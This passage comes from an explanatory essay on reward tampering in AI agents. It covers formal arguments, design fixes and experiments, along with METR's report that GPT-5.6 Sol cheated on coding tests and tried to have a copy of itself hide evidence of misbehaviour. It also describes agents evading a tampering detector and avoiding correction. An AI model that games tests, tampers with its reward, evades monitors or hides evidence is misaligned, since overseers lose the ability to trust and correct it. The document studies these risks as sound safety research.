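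Steve Byrnes objected that training can strengthen only what the agent tries. A robot that already wants living orchids, and understands how training works, may deliberately avoid planting a plastic one. Lukas Finnveden thought this plausible if the only way to cheat is to seize the reward mechanism, but less so if small errors in the reward are common, as they are when people grade the work. His distinction is a good one, because an agent can avoid seizing the reward mechanism much more easily than it can avoid ever learning what graders like.

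Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give a more formal reason to expect tampering. They consider an idealised agent that must learn its goal from what it observes. When people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

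With the magic box, the agent has two hypotheses: its reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. If nothing has ever blocked the camera, both have predicted every reward perfectly, so experience hasn't changed their relative probability. The agent can test them by holding the piece of paper in front of the camera, and it will find that the reward equals the number the camera sees. Its designers could cancel the reward whenever they see the paper, but then the agent can adopt the hypothesis that the reward equals the number the camera sees unless somebody cancels it.

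In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen sets out the assumptions behind the argument:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It doesn't begin by considering the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
- It can test them cheaply.
- Some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward.

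He thinks a chess program would fail the third, because "I get a reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a planet with a computer on it that evaluates chess games. Suppose that to run a test, an agent must give up the reward of 0.5 it would otherwise get for one step, and that controlling the camera would raise its reward to 1 at every later step. If the camera hypothesis takes 10 more bits to write down, AIXI's weighting makes it 1,024 times less likely, and the test is worthwhile for an agent with more than about a thousand steps ahead of it. If it takes 1,000 more bits, no agent will run long enough for the test to be worthwhile.

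In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion depends on all five assumptions, and Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates the second.

Cohen and Turner describe different agents. Cohen's agent already plans to get as much reward as possible and only has to find out what produces it, whereas Turner doubts that training will create a planner with that aim. Cohen's first assumption partly answers this doubt. An agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty tries at each, can't do well unless it works out what earns points in each new game. Turner similarly concedes that training on tasks as different as mazes and sonnets may repeatedly strengthen thoughts about reward, but thoughts about mazes only in mazes. The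 case for expecting reward-seekers is therefore stronger for general-purpose systems than for a robot that only tidies, but neither Cohen nor Turner has proved what such training will produce.

### Planning with the present reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007) faced the tampering problem when he designed agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that calculates their reward. His solution was to make the agent judge imagined futures by the reward function it has now. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* expresses the change as a single subscript. At step k, an ordinary agent maximises the expected sum over later steps t of

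R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ stands for the reward function's settings at that step. Schmidhuber's agent maximises the expected sum of

R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

so it can't raise its score by changing the settings later.

This design doesn't specify whether the agent should expect its own behaviour to change when the settings do. The realistic agent described earlier expects this, but the ignorant agent doesn't. Tom Everitt and his co-authors compare them in a small grid world where a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds, but by mistake the robot gets a point for each rock and loses one for each diamond. If it visits its user, the user corrects both settings. It can also change the settings itself by standing on certain squares. With two rocks and one diamond to collect, the agents end up with the following scores per step.

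| Agent | What it does | Score by its final settings | Score by the designers' standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | makes both rocks and diamonds worth 1, then collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| realistic | avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| ignorant | accepts the correction and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The realistic agent better modeled someone who keeps her goals, but here it does worst by the designers' standard because it preserves their mistake. The ignorant agent does best because it has no reason to avoid the user. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, so designers have to decide whether accidents or resistance to correction worries them more.

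This method requires a reward function and an agent that can predict future states well enough to apply the function to them. It removes the incentive to switch to an easier reward function, as long as nobody else reacts to the settings and the reward doesn't depend on them. The earlier theorem about self-modification had the same conditions. For the realistic agent, the settings must also carry no information about the world. If the user's corrections revealed where the diamonds were, the agent might provoke corrections to find out.

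Even when these conditions hold, an agent can fool the camera that supplies the reward function's input, and a badly chosen reward function is still a problem.

### Judging one action while taking another

Planning with the present reward function requires an agent that evaluates imagined futures. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) changes the training procedure instead. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the network's current probabilities. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor scores the other. Training then makes the scored action more or less likely. The score, called approval, accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to seek the highest approval at the current step.

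Suppose a robot is equally likely to water an orchid or press a button that adds 10 points to the next score it receives. The supervisor gives 1 point for watering and 0 for pressing the button.

| Action scored | Average score if the robot also carries it out | Average score if the program draws the two actions separately |
|---|---|---|
| water the orchid | 1 | 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 |
| press the button | 10 | 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 |

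In ordinary training, pressing the button looks 9 points better than watering. With separate draws, the button inflates both scores equally, so watering keeps its 1-point lead.

The general proof is short. Let k be the scored action, let c be the amount that tampering adds, and let g(k) be the adjustment to the network that makes k more likely. Since c depends on the action carried out, which the program draws independently of k, the average update is

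E[(approval + c) × g(k)] = E[approval × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)]

The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so E[g(k)] is 0. The last term is therefore also 0, and the tampering doesn't change the average direction of training.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score. If the button added 10 points only to scores for pressing it, then pressing would average 5 and watering 1, and the method would fail. The supervisor must also foresee an action's long-term effects well enough to score it. But unlike the consistency constraint, the method doesn't rely on the agent's own probabilities being accurate, so engineers can add it to ordinary neural-network training with few changes.

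Uesato and his colleagues tested it in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
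|---|---|---|
| ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| true rewards that it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Training on approval produced most of the improvement. Agents that sought only immediate approval had no reason to set up later chances to tamper, and they disturbed the blocks only when they came across them while collecting apples. Separating the two actions then reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering.

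The detector's results are a reason not to rely on penalties. It caught all the tampering by an earlier agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

This was an early test under favourable conditions. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so they reflected the task far better than a person's scores usually would. Most of the agents' results are averages of only two training runs.

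The training program strengthened block-pushing in the first row's agent because pushing blocks led to high feedback. This would have happened whether or not the network represented feedback at all, so the result does not show that the agent valued a large number. In the same experiments, Uesato and colleagues used a different method, Q-learning, to train two agents with identical feedback but slightly different learning rules. One tampered in 12 percent of episodes and the other in 19 percent. Knowing what feedback a system received is therefore not enough to work out what it optimises.

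### Drawing the routes to reward

Designers can miss an incentive if they look for it only by imagining what a clever agent might do. A causal influence diagram makes the search more systematic. It shows the agent's decisions, the things they might affect and the reward, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The diagram for an orchid robot with a camera would include these two routes:

action → orchid's health → picture → reward

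action → camera lens → picture → reward

An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if the diagram shows a route from one of its actions through that thing to the reward. The lens lies on such a route, so the designers have to consider whether the robot will tape a picture to it. The route doesn't prove that the robot has an incentive to do so, since the effect along it might be zero.

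*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses such diagrams to work out which designs remove which incentives. In an ordinary agent's diagram, one route runs from its action through tomorrow's reward function to tomorrow's reward. Planning with the present function removes the arrow from tomorrow's function to the reward. This leaves no route through tomorrow's function for the ignorant agent, but the realistic agent still has one because tomorrow's function affects tomorrow's actions, which is why it avoids the user.

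If something can affect the reward only through the agent's own later choices, the agent can gain from influencing it only by making it more informative. A soil report, for example, can help the orchid only through what the robot does after reading it, so the robot has a reason to want an accurate report rather than a flattering one.

Designers can apply this rule through value learning, treating the user's comments as evidence. In the world of rocks and diamonds, a robot that trusts its user goes straight to the user, learns that diamonds are good and collects them. Alternatively, the robot can use the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed a harmless fixed policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The robot then has nothing to gain by manipulating the user, as with the instruction about what an envelope would have contained without the agent.

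Both designs still give the robot a reason to gather information, which it might do by interrogating the user against her will. Either robot may also dismiss a genuine correction. The one that treats comments as evidence relies on its designers' assumptions about how people express their wishes, and if those are wrong, it may decide that a sincere complaint means nothing. The other ignores any complaint that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy. Everitt and his co-authors suggest adding some of the ignorant agent's indifference, so that the robot ignores the possibility that people will replace its learning process and has no reason to stop them.

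Designers draw a diagram from their own beliefs about what causes what, and one missing arrow can invalidate the result. For example, if other people can see the robot's reward function and treat the robot accordingly, as the landowner did with the botanist who cared about his sheep, the robot may have a reason to change that function after all.

The diagrams also describe the objective that designers gave the agent, but the trained network may pursue something else. Everitt and his co-authors explicitly leave that problem aside, so their results don't settle the dispute between Turner and Cohen.

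### What cheating on a test reveals

Current AI systems can get round a measurement in much more sophisticated ways than pushing blocks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Some of the model's intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges cheating in its documentation for the model.

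METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, and that METR estimates it from over 100 coding tasks. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
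|---|---|---|
| counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten 20-hour tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the four cheating attempts are excluded. So 20 hours could be above, below or exactly at its time horizon. Excluding cheating also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates robust, and it thinks the abilities of the model it tested are not significantly beyond those of other leading systems.

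GPT-5.6 Sol pursued a high score by forbidden means, but METR did not record why, so we can't conclude that the model values its score. A model that valued passing the tests would behave this way, but so would one that had picked up a habit of looking for hidden tests because that habit often came before a reward in training, or one that took "make the tests pass" as its only instruction. METR notes that the wording of the prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

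Cheating on a task that is too hard for an agent is especially weak evidence about its values. Suppose an agent gives a finished program a utility of 10 and a passing score a utility of 1. If it can't write the program, it can cheat for 1 or give up for 0, so it cheats, even though it values the program ten times as much as the score. An agent that cares only about the score would make the same choice.

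Turner's test requires a task the model can do honestly and a grader known to be broken. The model would learn that the grader rejects every correct program and accepts a certain useless one, and that a user needs the correct program. The agent with utilities of 10 and 1 would write the correct program, while the agent that cares only about the score would submit the useless one. A single choice wouldn't prove much, because the model might be following what it took to be the rules of the exercise. An experimenter would have to vary the wording, the type of task and the kind of score, as with the offers that tested whether the woman cared about her friend's loyalty or only about the good feeling she got from paying for it.

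A low rate of cheating wouldn't prove that a model values the task either. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved far less in this way, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. The confidentiality agreement for the evaluation required OpenAI to approve METR's post, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

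A model's motive for cheating matters to whoever has to fix the model, though not to a customer who receives a program that doesn't work. If cheating is a habit, closing the loopholes in the training tasks and rewarding honest failures might weaken it. But if the model values the score itself, closing some loopholes gives it a reason to look for others.

### More reason to act on the world

An agent that values living orchids has less reason to fool its own camera than one that values the camera's picture, but more reason to change the hillside. If its designers misdescribe the orchids, it will change the hillside in the wrong way.

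Suppose a gardening robot with the right goal is worth 10 points to its designers and one with a wrong goal costs them 20. A robot that tapes a picture to its lens and then does nothing is worth 0. If e is the chance that the designers have got the goal wrong, the robot that values outcomes is worth

10 × (1 − e) − 20 × e = 10 − 30e

and it is the better choice as long as e is below one in three. Now let the robot loose on fifty hillsides. With the right goal, it is worth 500. With a wrong one, it might cost 5,000, because it would leave no healthy hillside from which to replant the others. Its value is then 500 − 5,500e, and the designers should prefer the useless robot unless e is below one in eleven. The further an agent can reach, the surer its designers need to be about its goal.

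This comparison makes the useless robot look too safe, because it assumes that the robot will sit quietly with a picture on its lens. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker kept guarding its code after it had set its own reward, and Cohen expects a capable reward-seeker to guard against even a comet, however much this harms everyone else. An agent that values a signal is harmless only if something else limits what it can do or how far ahead it looks.

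In the Hear This Idea interview, he discusses several such limits. An agent that cares only about the next hour's reward probably can't take over the world in time to benefit, though its designers must make sure it can't break the clock that ends the hour. He also proposes sealing an agent in a room with a human operator and having it care only about rewards received before the operator leaves. The agent might flatter or mislead the operator, but it would have no reason to influence what happens outside the room after the operator leaves.

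These limits suit signals much better than outcomes. A reward can arrive within the hour, but keeping an orchid alive takes years. If the agent in the sealed room wanted the orchid to be alive next century, it would have reason to influence what the operator did after leaving. Designers could have it value only the orchid's health an hour from now, but then it might force the plant to bloom briefly and die.

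Another approach limits how unusual the agent's actions can be. A "quantilizer" imitates what people would do but picks from, say, the best tenth of their likely actions. This makes any action at most ten times as likely as it is in the imitation. If the imitation gives some catastrophic plan a chance of one in a million, the quantilizer will choose it at most once in 100,000 times. But if the agent picks from the best trillionth, it might choose the plan every time. Cohen points out that any sensible imitation will give strange actions some small probability because it can't rule them out. The more the designers push the agent to outperform people, the more its safety depends on how small those probabilities are.

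All these methods restrain an agent without improving its goal. *Reward Function Design* instead calls for research into which rewards, if any, would produce agents that are not "ruthless power-seeking consequentialists". It takes human social instincts as evidence that such rewards exist. Many people care how their friends' lives really go, and most of them do so without taking control of those lives.
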